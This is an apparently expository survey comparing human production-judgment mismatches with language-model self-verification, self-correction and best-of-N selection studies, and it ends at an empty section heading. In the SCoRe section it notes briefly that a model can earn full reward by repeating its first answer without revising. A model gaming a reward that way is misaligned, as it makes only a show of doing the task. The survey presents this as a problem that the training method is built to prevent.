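The errors are concentrated where the right answer is "no", so a tendency to say "yes" probably contributes. It can't be the only cause, because the children had no trouble rejecting "himself" when it was wrong.

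The near-perfect production score is less impressive than it looks, because when one animal hit another, the children avoided the pronoun 95% of the time and said something like "The elephant is hitting the crocodile". Still, they used "him" in only four of the 769 descriptions where it would have been wrong, even though they accepted that mistake from others.

These results need not conflict. A speaker only has to choose the best wording for a meaning, while a listener has to rule out other meanings the wording might have. Kuijper and colleagues favour an explanation in which adults rule out the wrong reading of "him" by considering what else the speaker could have said. A speaker who meant the elephant itself would have said "himself". In this explanation, children who cannot yet reliably do this treat "him" as ambiguous. Consistent with this, children who were better at reasoning about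 other people's beliefs or at stopping a response did better on pronouns. But neither link remained significant once the analysis included age, so general development might explain both.

Small changes to the test can remove children's problem with interpreting pronouns. *Coherent discourse solves the pronoun interpretation problem* (Spenader, Smits and Hendriks, 2008) tested 83 Dutch children aged four to six. The children made many mistakes after "Here you see an elephant and an alligator. The elephant is hitting him." When the first sentence mentioned only the alligator, the mistakes disappeared. *What's the topic?* (Hendriks and Banga, 2009) tested 24 adults on similar sentences. They made hardly any errors but took longer to respond when the introduction mentioned both animals. Kiguchi and Thornton used more complicated sentences and found that 15 children, averaging under five years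 old, rejected the forbidden reading in 50 of 60 trials. Some researchers therefore suspect that the original effect is an artifact of the experiments.

Word order is another example besides pronouns. In *Production Before Comprehension in the Emergence of Transitive Constructions*, Cannizzaro and Hendriks (2020) describe how two-year-olds learning English or Dutch usually put subjects and objects in the right order but often misread that order in other people's sentences. Hendriks, de Hoop and Lamers argue in *Asymmetries in Language Use Reveal Asymmetries in the Grammar* that one grammar can play different roles in speaking and understanding. If they are right, speaking and understanding can differ without relying on two separate stores of knowledge.

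### Speakers who make a difference they don't hear

Adults can also produce distinctions that they fail to notice. Linguists often test whether two words sound alike in a dialect by having a speaker say both and then judge whether they are the same. *Near-mergers and the suspension of phonemic contrast* (Labov, Karen and Miller, 1991) describes several communities where speakers pronounce two words differently but judge them to be the same, a pattern it calls a *near-merger*. Linguists had long assumed this was impossible, since a speaker would have to hear a difference to learn it.

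One speaker, Dan Jones, a 16-year-old from Albuquerque, consistently judged that "fool" and "full" sounded the same. When he read the words as a pair, he pronounced them alike. When he later recorded them for other people to identify, their vowels were distinct with one exception. His girlfriend and her brother had great trouble telling which word he was saying, but they were right 83% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

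This shows that the recordings contained a usable difference, but it doesn't show that Jones was unable to hear it. He judged whether the words were the same, while the listeners had to pick one word or the other. A faint difference may be enough for a forced choice but not for calling two words different. Hu and Levy found a similar effect of format in language models, which judged sentences better in pairs than one at a time.

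Labov and colleagues also report Marianna Di Paolo's study of three generations in Salt Lake City. Participants matched words such as "pool" to the vowel in "food" or to other vowels, and Di Paolo compared their choices with their pronunciation.

| Generation | Matched to another vowel: men | Matched to another vowel: women | Pronounced with another vowel: men | Pronounced with another vowel: women |
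|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 8% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Middle | 17% | 17% | 0% | 8% |
| Youngest | 20% | 27% | 20% | 47% |

The older speakers kept the traditional vowel more reliably in their speech than in their judgments. Among the youngest women, pronunciation had changed more than judgment. Each percentage is based on only 12 or 15 cases, so the exact figures are imprecise, but the gap between speech and judgment seems to have changed direction within one community.

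### Rejecting one's own argument

People can also reject their own work when they believe someone else wrote it. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016), 237 people solved five short logic problems and explained their answers. They then saw each problem again, with their earlier answer alongside a different answer and argument attributed to another participant, and could switch to the other answer.

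On one problem, the researchers presented each participant's real answer and argument as the other person's, and told the participant that they had given a different answer. Exactly one of the two answers was correct.

About half the participants said afterwards that they had noticed, and the researchers analysed the rest. These participants rejected their own argument 56% of the time, including 66% of the time when it was for a wrong answer and 41% when it was for a right one. In a second experiment with 174 people, the rates were 58% overall, 69% for wrong answers and 43% for right ones.

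The second experiment also measured how critical people were while writing their arguments. Participants first gave a quick answer, then had to justify it and could change it. They changed 13% of right answers and 17% of wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Writing an argument therefore did little to help people notice their mistakes, though they noticed many when the same argument was presented as someone else's.

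The participants were not very accurate validators, though. In the first experiment, 44 of the 108 analysed answers (41%) were right, and participants made the correct decision about 68 (63%). Someone who rejected every argument would have been correct 59% of the time, so most of the apparent improvement from 41% to 63% could have come from sticking with the answer that the researchers supplied. Better evidence of judgment is that participants rejected wrong answers more often than right ones.

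The participants who missed the swap were less accurate than those who reported it. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that some may have paid little attention to the problems or to their own answers.

The swap also changed which answer participants thought they had given, so authorship may not have caused the rejections. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe other work in which people judged equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect their evaluation. Trouche and colleagues think disagreement explains the rejections, because people examine an argument more carefully when they dispute its conclusion. A similar test for language models would vary the label naming an argument's author separately from the answer the model appears to have given earlier.

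PsyPost's *We know when we're being lazy thinkers* covers research suggesting that people who answer an easier question in place of a hard one have some sense that they are doing so. If so, they give an answer despite doubting it, which resembles a judgment that fails to control the output.

### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

People can contradict themselves even when there is no fact to remember or error to find. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of imaginary bets such as these:

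- **Safer bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **Riskier bet:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The first bet is worth $3.95 on average and the second $3.94. The students chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the riskier bet higher |
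|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Choices and prices conflicted in 45.6% of cases, so agreement was not much better than chance. But in nearly all the conflicts, students chose the safer bet and priced the riskier one higher, and 127 of them did so every time they chose the safer bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether random mistakes could produce this. Suppose that a person has one true preference, which favours the safer bet with probability p, and sometimes misreports it when choosing or pricing. Call the two consistent shares in the table a and d, and the two inconsistent ones b and c. The rates of misreporting then cancel out, leaving

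p × (1 − p) = (a × d − b × c) / [(a + d) − (b + c)]

For these data, the right side is about 0.29. But p × (1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is 0.5, so random error alone cannot explain the results.

The effect persisted under more careful conditions. In another experiment, 14 students played for real money, answered every question three times, and saw their earlier responses before the final round. They chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher in 32.1% of cases, and did the reverse in 4.8%. When the researchers explained the inconsistency to 11 of the students, six quickly changed at least one response. Three changed only after hearing how someone could exploit their preferences to take their points repeatedly, and two refused to change anything. Casino patrons showed the same kind of reversal in Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

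The prices people set for bets can conflict with their choices between them. The proposed cause is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little, whereas they have no such starting point when choosing. The two tasks therefore lead people to weigh the same information differently, and it may be a mistake to look for one true preference behind both responses. The same may apply to language models when they write a text and then rate it, especially in matters of taste.

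### How speakers catch their own errors

People also judge their output while producing it. A speaker may say "turn left, I mean right" without any prompting. According to Willem Levelt's *perceptual loop* theory, speakers check what they say with the same system they use to understand others. In this theory, the system receives their inner speech before they say it aloud, and then the sound of their voice.

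Speakers sometimes stop after the first sound of a wrong word, too soon to have heard it and reacted, which supports the idea of an inner check. Hearing also matters, because when Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) replaced words in speakers' audio feedback as they spoke, the speakers often accepted a substituted word as their own.

But people can't be relying on comprehension alone to monitor their own speech. Some people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, understand speech well but miss their own errors, while others have poor comprehension but still detect them. Rival theories place part of the monitor in the production system, where close competition between two words can signal a likely mistake. In near-mergers, speakers pronounce two sounds differently but report hearing no difference, which also suggests that something besides conscious listening keeps the sounds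 apart.

A language model also reads its earlier tokens as it writes, and similar probabilities for several possible next tokens can be a sign of a possible error. Asking the model to judge its finished answer tests a different process, so a fair comparison should not equate people's spontaneous repairs with the model's judgments.

### What a fair human baseline needs

A human baseline should have the same people produce and judge answers to the same questions, which *The Generative AI Paradox* did not do.

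The judging task must not depend on people remembering their own answers. Unlike a model in a new conversation, a person can remember what they wrote, and about half of Trouche and colleagues' participants reported noticing the swap within minutes. A longer delay would help, but people may also forget the subject matter, so a second group should answer the questions again after the same delay to show how much people's answers change in that time. Researchers could also use closely matched questions for the two tasks. Kuijper and colleagues did something similar by never showing a child the same picture in both tasks.

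Difficulty is harder to match between people and models. The test should include equal numbers of right and wrong candidates, written in similar styles, and the wrong answers should mislead people about as often as they mislead models. Researchers should compare people and models that are equally good at producing answers, and correct both groups' judging scores for guessing.

Researchers who compare people's answers with their verdicts should also repeat some questions to measure random error. If a person misreports 10% of answers and, independently, 10% of verdicts on yes-or-no questions, the answers and verdicts will conflict 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), even if the person's beliefs are consistent.

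No experiment described here gave people and models the same test under all these conditions, so any comparison is provisional. Still, several findings about models do not look unusual beside human behavior. People recognize things they cannot recall, reject their own arguments, and give conflicting responses when the form of the question changes. Children accept sentences they would not say. Adults with near-mergers pronounce two sounds differently but judge them to be the same, so a model that produces better than it judges is not strange for that reason alone.

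Human parallels are harder to find for conflicts on simple questions that a model can clearly answer. An adult who answers "15" to 7 + 8 would rarely call that answer false a moment later. Adults who know the answer to a trivia question would probably also reject most wrong alternatives, which PaLM-2 did not do. Researchers could test this by giving people the same trivia questions and wrong answers that PaLM-2 received.

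## Correcting answers without outside feedback

In *intrinsic self-correction*, a model criticizes and revises its own answer without outside information about whether the answer is wrong. A model that can judge its own answers should be able to improve them this way. In 2023, the method usually made answers worse, but newer models often benefit from it, most clearly on tasks where mistakes are easy to check.

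### When revising lowers accuracy

To improve a wrong answer, the model has to detect that something is wrong, find the error, and write a better answer. It also has to leave right answers unchanged, which matters more as models improve because more of their initial answers are right.

Suppose that revising repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones:

| Accuracy before | Repaired | Spoiled | Accuracy after |
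|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 points | 4 points | 48% |
| 67% | 6.7 points | 6.7 points | 67% |
| 80% | 4 points | 8 points | 76% |
| 95% | 1 point | 9.5 points | 86.5% |

The same behavior helps a weak model and harms a strong one. If p is the starting accuracy, c the share of wrong answers repaired and s the share of right answers spoiled, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × c − p × s

This is zero when p = c / (c + s), which is two-thirds here. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that a model that starts at 75% accuracy has to repair wrong answers at three times the rate it spoils right ones to keep its accuracy from falling, and a model that starts at 95% has to repair them at 19 times the rate. More rounds don't help a strong model either, because if the two rates stayed the same, each round would bring accuracy closer to two-thirds.

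A validator that performs better than chance can still produce these rates. For example, it might reject 40% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and revision might then correct half of the rejected wrong answers and make half of the rejected right answers wrong. In that case, a model whose initial accuracy is above two-thirds would do better to ignore the validator.

### The failures of 2023

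In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-correction on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA), and trivia questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). The model answered, reviewed its answer, and then answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. In a second version, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right.

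| Model and dataset | First answer | After two rounds | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

Earlier studies had reported large gains on these datasets. Huang and colleagues attribute those gains to the use of the answer key, which kept the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy could not fall.

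On a multiple-choice test, the answer key also makes guessing much easier. CommonSenseQA has five options, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option would correct half of them on average within two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy to 87.9% and GPT-4's to 91.0%. When the models corrected their own answers, GPT-3.5 scored only slightly higher than this, and GPT-4 scored lower.

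GPT-4's result on GSM8K shows how little room a strong model has to improve by correcting its own answers. After one round of self-correction, its score fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. As Reitich notes, it had only 9 wrong answers to fix, so it must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones.

Part of the drop in accuracy came from the wording of the request. Llama-2's GSM8K accuracy fell from 62.0% to 43.5% in one round when Huang and colleagues asked it to report any serious problems with its answer, but only to 58.0% when they asked it to verify whether the answer was correct. With the second wording, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell by half a point, or one question in 200. None of the three wordings they tried raised either model's accuracy.

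Some earlier gains from self-correction were instead due to a poor first prompt. In one task, the model had to write text containing a given set of words. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put clearer instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% without any revision, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

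### GPT-4's checks compared with a program's

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, separated the quality of the verdicts from the quality of the revisions. They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds:

- **Game of 24:** combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
- **Graph coloring:** color the points of a network so that no two connected points match.
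- **Blocksworld:** plan a series of moves that stacks blocks in a given order.
- **Mystery Blocksworld:** solve the same planning problems with the names disguised.

Either GPT-4 or a program that never makes mistakes checked each answer, for up to 15 rounds. In the column for the program, the only feedback GPT-4 got was that its answer was wrong. In the column for fresh attempts, GPT-4 got no feedback, and the program checked 15 separate answers to the same prompt.

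| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 checks | Program checks | Fresh attempts | Right answers GPT-4 rejected | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% | 97.1% | 0.5% |

On graph coloring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly all of its answers, including almost all of the right ones. Its verdicts on graph colorings were correct 72.4% of the time, but rejecting every coloring would have been correct 76.4% of the time. Self-correction helped only on Blocksworld, which was also the only task where GPT-4 rejected most wrong answers, accepted most right ones, and did not start with very low accuracy.

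A long loop also gives the validator many chances to accept a mistake. GPT-4 accepted about one in ten wrong answers in the Game of 24. If that rate applied independently to 15 wrong attempts in a row, the loop would have an 81% chance of stopping on one of them.

Fresh attempts did about as well as revisions guided by the program, so most of the benefit came from making enough guesses and checking them reliably. Stechly and colleagues also report that more detailed feedback made very little difference, which is true of three tasks but not of Blocksworld, where accuracy rose from 60% to 87% when the program also identified the first error.

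Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reached a similar conclusion from a survey of work up to May 2024. Models could usually revise well when they had reliable feedback, but could not produce that feedback themselves. The survey found no convincing case of self-correction by prompting alone on general tasks. It identified three situations in which revision did work:

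- The task is unusually easy to check. For example, a model asked to list politicians born in New York can check each name separately.
- Outside feedback is available, such as the result of running a program.
- Developers have trained the model to correct answers, often with more than 100,000 examples.

Kamoi and colleagues also argue that a fair test must start from the best first answer the model can give, and that claiming to beat other methods requires comparing them using similar amounts of computation. Huang and colleagues had made such a comparison for a method in which several copies of a model debate their answers. On GSM8K, debate with nine responses scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%.

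### Missing an error in its own text

A model may fail to correct an error because it can't, or because nothing prompts it to try. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested which is the case by placing the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. If the model corrects the user but not itself, the failure can't be due to a lack of knowledge.

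This table shows how often 14 open models that do not reason before answering reached the right answer despite the error:

| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own text | Own text followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics with an inserted error | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Mathematics with errors from real model solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

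Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own text / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The average blind spot was 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%. In reasoning models, the blind spot was small or negative.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the training data. In several common training sets for ordinary chat models, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from reasoning models cut its blind spot by 76%. On school mathematics, its accuracy with the error in its own text rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its accuracy with the error in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which accounts for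 part of the reduction.

Something other than authorship may explain the blind spot. A model has to write a new reply to a user's message, but it can stop after an error in its own text. Tsui's design can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of authorship. The test also contains only wrong answers, so it can't measure how often the word "Wait" would cause a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

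Still, these results come close to showing that a model can make a judgment that does not determine its output. Tsui used the average difference between Llama's hidden states in the two conditions to shift the states for the model's own text towards those for a user's message. On school mathematics, this raised the correction rate from 1.9% to 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. The model was therefore able to correct many errors that it normally did not correct, but Tsui did not show that it had already detected them before the shift.

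The blind spot matters less for mistakes that models make naturally. When Tsui took small models' own uncorrected errors and put them in the user's message, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, and some of those may have been lucky second attempts. In most cases, then, the models still failed when the error appeared to come from the user, perhaps because they didn't know how to solve the problem.

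### Training a model to revise

Developers can use an answer key to train models to revise their answers better, even though the models have no key when they later revise. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues first tried ordinary fine-tuning on examples of wrong answers followed by right ones. The model learned to correct the mistakes in the examples, but not the different mistakes it made after training. It also learned to change its answers very little. When the researchers added examples in which both answers were right, one version no longer corrected any wrong answers or spoiled any right ones.

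Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own attempts, avoids the mismatch between the mistakes in the examples and the model's own. But the model can still earn a full reward by giving the best first answer it can and then repeating it. Kumar and colleagues discourage this with a two-stage method called SCoRe:

1. They reward a right second answer while penalizing any change in how the model writes its first one. The model can then improve only by revising.
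2. They reward both answers and add a bonus to the second, equal to a constant times (second reward − first reward). Repairing an answer earns extra, and spoiling one costs extra.

The table gives repaired and spoiled answers as shares of all problems. The mathematics results are for Gemini 1.5 Flash and the programming results for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

| Task and training | First answer right | Second answer right | Repaired | Spoiled |
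|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no extra training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Mathematics, fine-tuned on wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Mathematics, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Programming, no extra training | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Programming, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

In mathematics, revising lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points after it. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The untrained model may have made so many of these changes partly because the prompt included a warning that there might be an error "because of lack of understanding of the question". In programming, most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers.

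These figures also give the initial accuracy below which revising helps each model. In mathematics, before SCoRe training, the model corrected 9.7% of its wrong answers and made 30% of its right ones wrong, so revising would have helped only if its initial accuracy had been below about 24%. After training, the rates were 14.5% and 2.3%, and the threshold was about 86%.

### Prompting newer models to revise

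By 2026, simply asking a model to revise its answer often worked. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on several tasks, two of which gave very different results. One is finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to check. The other is answering multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Repaired and spoiled answers are again given as shares of all questions.

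| Model | Logic: before → after | Logic: repaired / spoiled | Exam: before → after | Exam: repaired / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 32.5% / 2.1% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 9.0% / 6.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 17.9% / 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 11.0% / 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 14.5% / 0.4% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 15.0% / 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 22.6% / 0.4% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 15.5% / 8.5% |
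| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.0% / 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 10.6% / 9.3% |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the logic task and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the exam.)

The logic results are strong evidence that these models can correct themselves. Claude Haiku corrected almost three-quarters of its wrong answers and did not change any right answers to wrong ones.

The exam results are much weaker evidence. Every model's score rose, but only the gains for DeepSeek and Flash Lite were statistically significant. Claude Haiku changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 12% of its wrong answers. Its score still rose because it started with few right answers. This looks more like answering again from scratch than finding mistakes.

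The tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, fell between these extremes. On its open questions, revision raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 35.3% to 47.0%, but Gemini Pro's only from 80.9% to 82.3%. On its multiple-choice questions, Mistral Large and Claude Haiku did slightly worse after revising. Models generally gained more on the types of problems that two other language models had rated as easier to verify, with a correlation of 0.65.

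Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other ways of using the same amount of computation, such as sampling more answers, so some of the gain may come from making a second attempt rather than from judging the first.

Stronger models may also gain less because their remaining mistakes are harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's. DeepSeek's errors more often came from setting up the problem wrongly or from faulty logic. GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors after three rounds, while DeepSeek corrected 20% in the first round and then stopped improving.

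### How often reasoning models change an answer

Reasoning models check their work as they write, without a separate request. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured what these checks achieve in eight open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each model. Another language model marked every point at which a solution reached a possible final answer. Kang and colleagues then compared each answer with the next one.

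More than 90% of the checks left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Since accuracy rose, the checks must have corrected more answers than they spoiled.

The 2% figure understates how useful the checks are because it is a share of all checks, including the many that follow an answer that is already right. If 75% of first answers are right and checking raises accuracy by 2.5 points, checking has corrected a net 10% of the wrong answers. The figure also leaves out any mistakes the model corrected before reaching its first full answer.

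*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied shifts in approach partway through a solution, often marked by phrases such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate". In versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama trained to reason, these shifts appeared in only about 6.3% of solutions and generally did not raise accuracy. But models may shift mainly when a solution is going badly, so simply comparing solutions with and without shifts could understate how much a shift helps.

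Tsui's finding that reasoning models have almost no blind spot does not necessarily contradict these results, because Tsui's main test uses inserted errors, many of which the model would not have made itself. When a reasoning model reaches a wrong answer after pages of work, any checks it made along the way have already failed to catch the error, and another check by the same model is likely to miss it too.

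Checking may help more as part of a model's training data than as a step the model takes when answering. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions that stopped after either the first or the sixth appearance of an answer, keeping the total amount of text equal. The longer solutions raised final accuracy by about 4.1 points more than the shorter ones. About 3.8 points of that came from better first answers and 0.3 from corrections made afterward.

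## Choosing among several answers by the model's own verdict

A model that revises an answer can make it worse. A safer use of the validator is to have the model write several answers and keep the ones it rates highly, without revising them. This helps only if the answers differ in quality and the verdicts reflect the difference.

### Filtering and best-of-N

*Filtering* discards the answers that the validator rejects. In the earlier example of 100 answers, keeping only the 66 that the validator accepted raises accuracy from 60% to 82%, a selection gain of 22 points. It also leaves 34 questions unanswered, including six that the model had answered correctly.

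*Reranking* sorts several answers to the same question by the validator's score, and best-of-N returns the top one. Suppose each answer has a probability p of being right, and the validator prefers a right answer to a wrong one with probability d. Best-of-2 then changes accuracy by

gain = p × (1 − p) × (2d − 1)

The validator in the example accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it picks at random when both answers get the same verdict, d is 0.8, and best-of-2 raises accuracy from 60% to 74.4%. Sampling more answers brings accuracy closer to 82% but never above it, because a yes-or-no verdict can't separate accepted wrong answers from accepted right ones.

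These figures assume that the questions are equally hard. Suppose instead that the model always gets 60 of the questions right and the other 40 wrong. Filtering still reaches 82%, but best-of-N gains nothing, because the answers to any one question are equally good. A validator can therefore filter well by recognizing hard questions, even if it can't pick the best answer to a single question.

### Early evidence

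In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested filtering on models with up to 52 billion parameters, using trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, school mathematics and programming. They kept answers whose P(True), the probability the model gave to the answer being true, was above 50%. These answers were right much more often than the average answer, and the difference grew with model size. They took this as a sign that verification improves faster than generation. But they filtered across questions, so the larger models may just be better at recognizing which questions they tend to get wrong.

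The validator did better, mainly on tasks with short answers, when it was given five of the model's answers before judging one of them. Part of the benefit may come from counting how often each answer appears. In the paper's example, which asks for the third president of the United States, "Thomas Jefferson" appears twice among the five answers and every other name appears once.

Saunders and colleagues avoided the problem of question difficulty by comparing two answers to the same question. They trained models on human examples to write answers, judge whether an answer had flaws, and write critiques. Their main task was to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. They compared the average answer with the better of two answers, chosen in one of two ways:

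- by the validator's score
- by critiques, where the model criticized each answer and a person rated how serious the flaw was.

Choosing by the validator's score beat the average answer, except on tasks that the models could not do at all. On summaries, it also worked better than choosing by critiques, and this advantage did not shrink in larger models. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the models can detect flaws that their critiques leave out. They also note that the validator may recognize different human labelers' writing styles and learn whose answers tend to have flaws. On addition and reading comprehension, critiques worked better than scores. People labeled the validators' training examples, so these gains don't come from the models' own judgment alone.

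### One choice among four answers

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models by prompting alone. Each model wrote four answers to a question at a temperature of 0.7, then was shown all four and chose the best. The researchers compared the chosen answer with one picked at random from the same four, so the difference is a selection gain.

The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and open-ended instructions. Jiang and colleagues report no significant gain in 54 of 56 tests, although their table has only 55 results because they left out GPT-4 on the open-ended instructions. The two significant gains were both on trivia, where LLaMA-2 70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5 gained 2.1 points.

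This is weak evidence that choosing doesn't help. Jiang and colleagues made "no gain" their null hypothesis, and failing to reject it does not confirm it, since the test may be too small to detect a real gain. GSM8K has 1,319 problems. If either the chosen answer or the random one, but not both, is right on 20% of them, the observed gain must be about two percentage points to be significant, so the test would usually miss a true gain of one point.

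The results for the strongest models suggest a small gain. For LLaMA-3 70B, its instruction-tuned version, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 14 of the 15 differences were positive. If positive and negative differences were equally likely and independent, this would happen about once in 2,000 times. But the differences are not fully independent, because the models answered the same questions.

Some of the p-values also look too high. On trivia, LLaMA-2 13B gained 1.4 points, which is about 251 of the 17,944 questions the paper lists. With that many questions, p could be at most about 0.03, but the paper gives 0.07. The researchers may have run the test on a smaller sample.

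Some of the losses came from formatting. LLaMA-2 7B's trivia accuracy fell from 37.1% to 20.2% when it chose its own answer, but 25.8% of its replies did not name a valid option, and the researchers scored each of those as if the model had chosen the worst of the four answers.

The models chose much better when the wrong answers were easier to spot. When Jiang and colleagues replaced wrong trivia answers with right answers to other questions, the models did far better than random picking. They could do the task, but had trouble rejecting the kinds of mistakes they make themselves.

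### Selection gain over 128 answers

Song and colleagues measured selection gain with many more answers per question. Let f(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, and w(y) the weight that the validator's score gives it. The reweighted probability is

f_w(y) = f(y) × w(y) / (sum of f × w over all answers)

In filtering, w is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, and selection gain is the change in average accuracy from f to f_w.

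A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, so they also calculate a relative gain for each question and average it over all questions:

relative gain = (accuracy after selection − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

For a question where selection raises accuracy from 60% to 82%, the relative gain is 22/40, or 55%.

They drew 128 answers to each question from base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had the same model judge each answer. They scored the answers in three main ways:

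- the probability of the word "Correct" compared with "Incorrect"
- a written verdict or a score from 1 to 10, with a short justification
- a knockout tournament, in which the model compares answers in pairs.

The table shows the results for the Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K. The "probability" column covers the top fifth of answers to each question, and the "written score" columns cover answers that score at least 8.

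| Parameters | Accuracy | Gain: probability | Gain: written score | Relative gain: written score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | +2.7 | +1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | +4.6 | +2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | +7.4 | +1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | −5.6 | +1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | −2.0 | +1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | +4.8 | +2.5 | 15.0% |

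Song and colleagues conclude that with suitable scoring, the relative gain rises steadily with pretraining compute. The 7-billion-parameter model is an exception in this table. Much of the rise occurs because larger models leave fewer errors to fix. Between 4 and 72 billion parameters, the gain in points hardly changes, while the share of wrong answers falls by half.

They also write that small models gain nothing under nearly every scoring method, and give Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B as examples. Only Qwen-1.5 0.5B fits the claim. When answers were scored by the probability of "Correct", Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.4 points and Llama-2 7B gained 2.2.

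Song and colleagues found that selection barely helped on factual questions, with gains ranging from −2.3 to +0.8 points across all the models. But they scored these answers only by the probability of "Correct", the method that gave erratic results on mathematics, so written verdicts might have done better.

Gains also shrink when developers train a model on its selected answers and repeat the process. On GSM8K, the selection gain fell to almost zero within two or three rounds in models of every size tested. The answers became less varied, which left less to choose from. Variety did not shrink when an answer key replaced the validator, so it probably shrinks because the validator accepts some wrong answers and the model learns to repeat them.

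### How both studies can be right

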